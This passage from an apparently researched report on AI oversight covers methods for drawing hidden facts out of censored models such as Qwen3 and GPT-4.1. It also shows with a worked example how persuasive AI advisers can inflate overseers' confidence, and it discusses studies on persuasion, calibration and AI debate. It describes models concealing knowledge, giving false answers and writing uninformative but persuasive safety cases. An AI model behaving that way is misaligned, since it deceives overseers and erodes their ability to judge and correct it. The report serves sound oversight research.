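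Some methods also worked in this more natural case. Training on honest answers about unrelated subjects made the censored models more truthful, much as training on factual mistakes had helped get GPT-4.1 to disclose what it was hiding. A censored model asked to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model judging the same answers. Several of the best methods for getting truthful answers also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

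Other results differed between the two studies. Writing part of the model's response for it had recovered none of the secret details from GPT-4.1, but it drew many more facts out of Qwen3. The two teams used different versions of this technique, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to rank methods on planted faults alone. No method in Casademunt and colleagues' study eliminated false answers.

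Censorship only partly resembles the case that worries assessors. Developers put the censorship there on purpose, and the researchers knew which subjects to ask about and had another model to supply the facts. An assessor looking for an unintended aim has none of these advantages. Success on censored models therefore makes it more plausible that a method will work on natural faults, but it doesn't show how often the method would find faults that nobody has thought to look for.

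### When the overseer relies on an AI

Overseers increasingly ask AI systems to help judge other AI systems. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. Such help can catch mistakes, but it can also raise an overseer's confidence without making the overseer right more often.

Suppose an overseer judges 100 models, of which 60 are safe, and starts out 60% confident that each one is safe. An AI adviser writes a persuasive case for the safety of every model, whether or not it is safe. These arguments contain no information, so the overseer should stay at 60%. But if the overseer thinks the adviser is four times as likely to write such a persuasive case for a safe model as for an unsafe one, the overseer's confidence rises to 86% for every model. Observing outcomes would soon show the overseer that 40 of the 100 models were unsafe, but without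 outcomes nothing corrects the overconfidence.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study did not measure whether people ended up better or worse calibrated.

Other experiments measured the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's own confidence.

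People can also misjudge how much an AI helped them, even after using it. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. Beforehand they expected the tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Each developer saw every task finished but never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so they could not compare the two times.

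Those tools are long out of date, and today's are much more useful, but self-reports remain hard to interpret. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The poll result is consistent with the estimate that models are improving twice as fast, because people can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run.

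Hearing from a second AI adviser may help overseers judge whether a system is trustworthy. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues on disputed factual claims about COVID-19, people who read a debate between two AI advisers judged the claims more accurately than people who consulted one, and their confidence was better calibrated. The researchers could measure this because the claims had known answers. Overseers who use debate to judge a model's hidden aims have to assume that it helps there too. They also need at least one adviser that knows about any flaw and is willing to point it out. Two copies of the same model may both miss it, and an overseer who hears no convincing objection may take that as a sign that there is no flaw.
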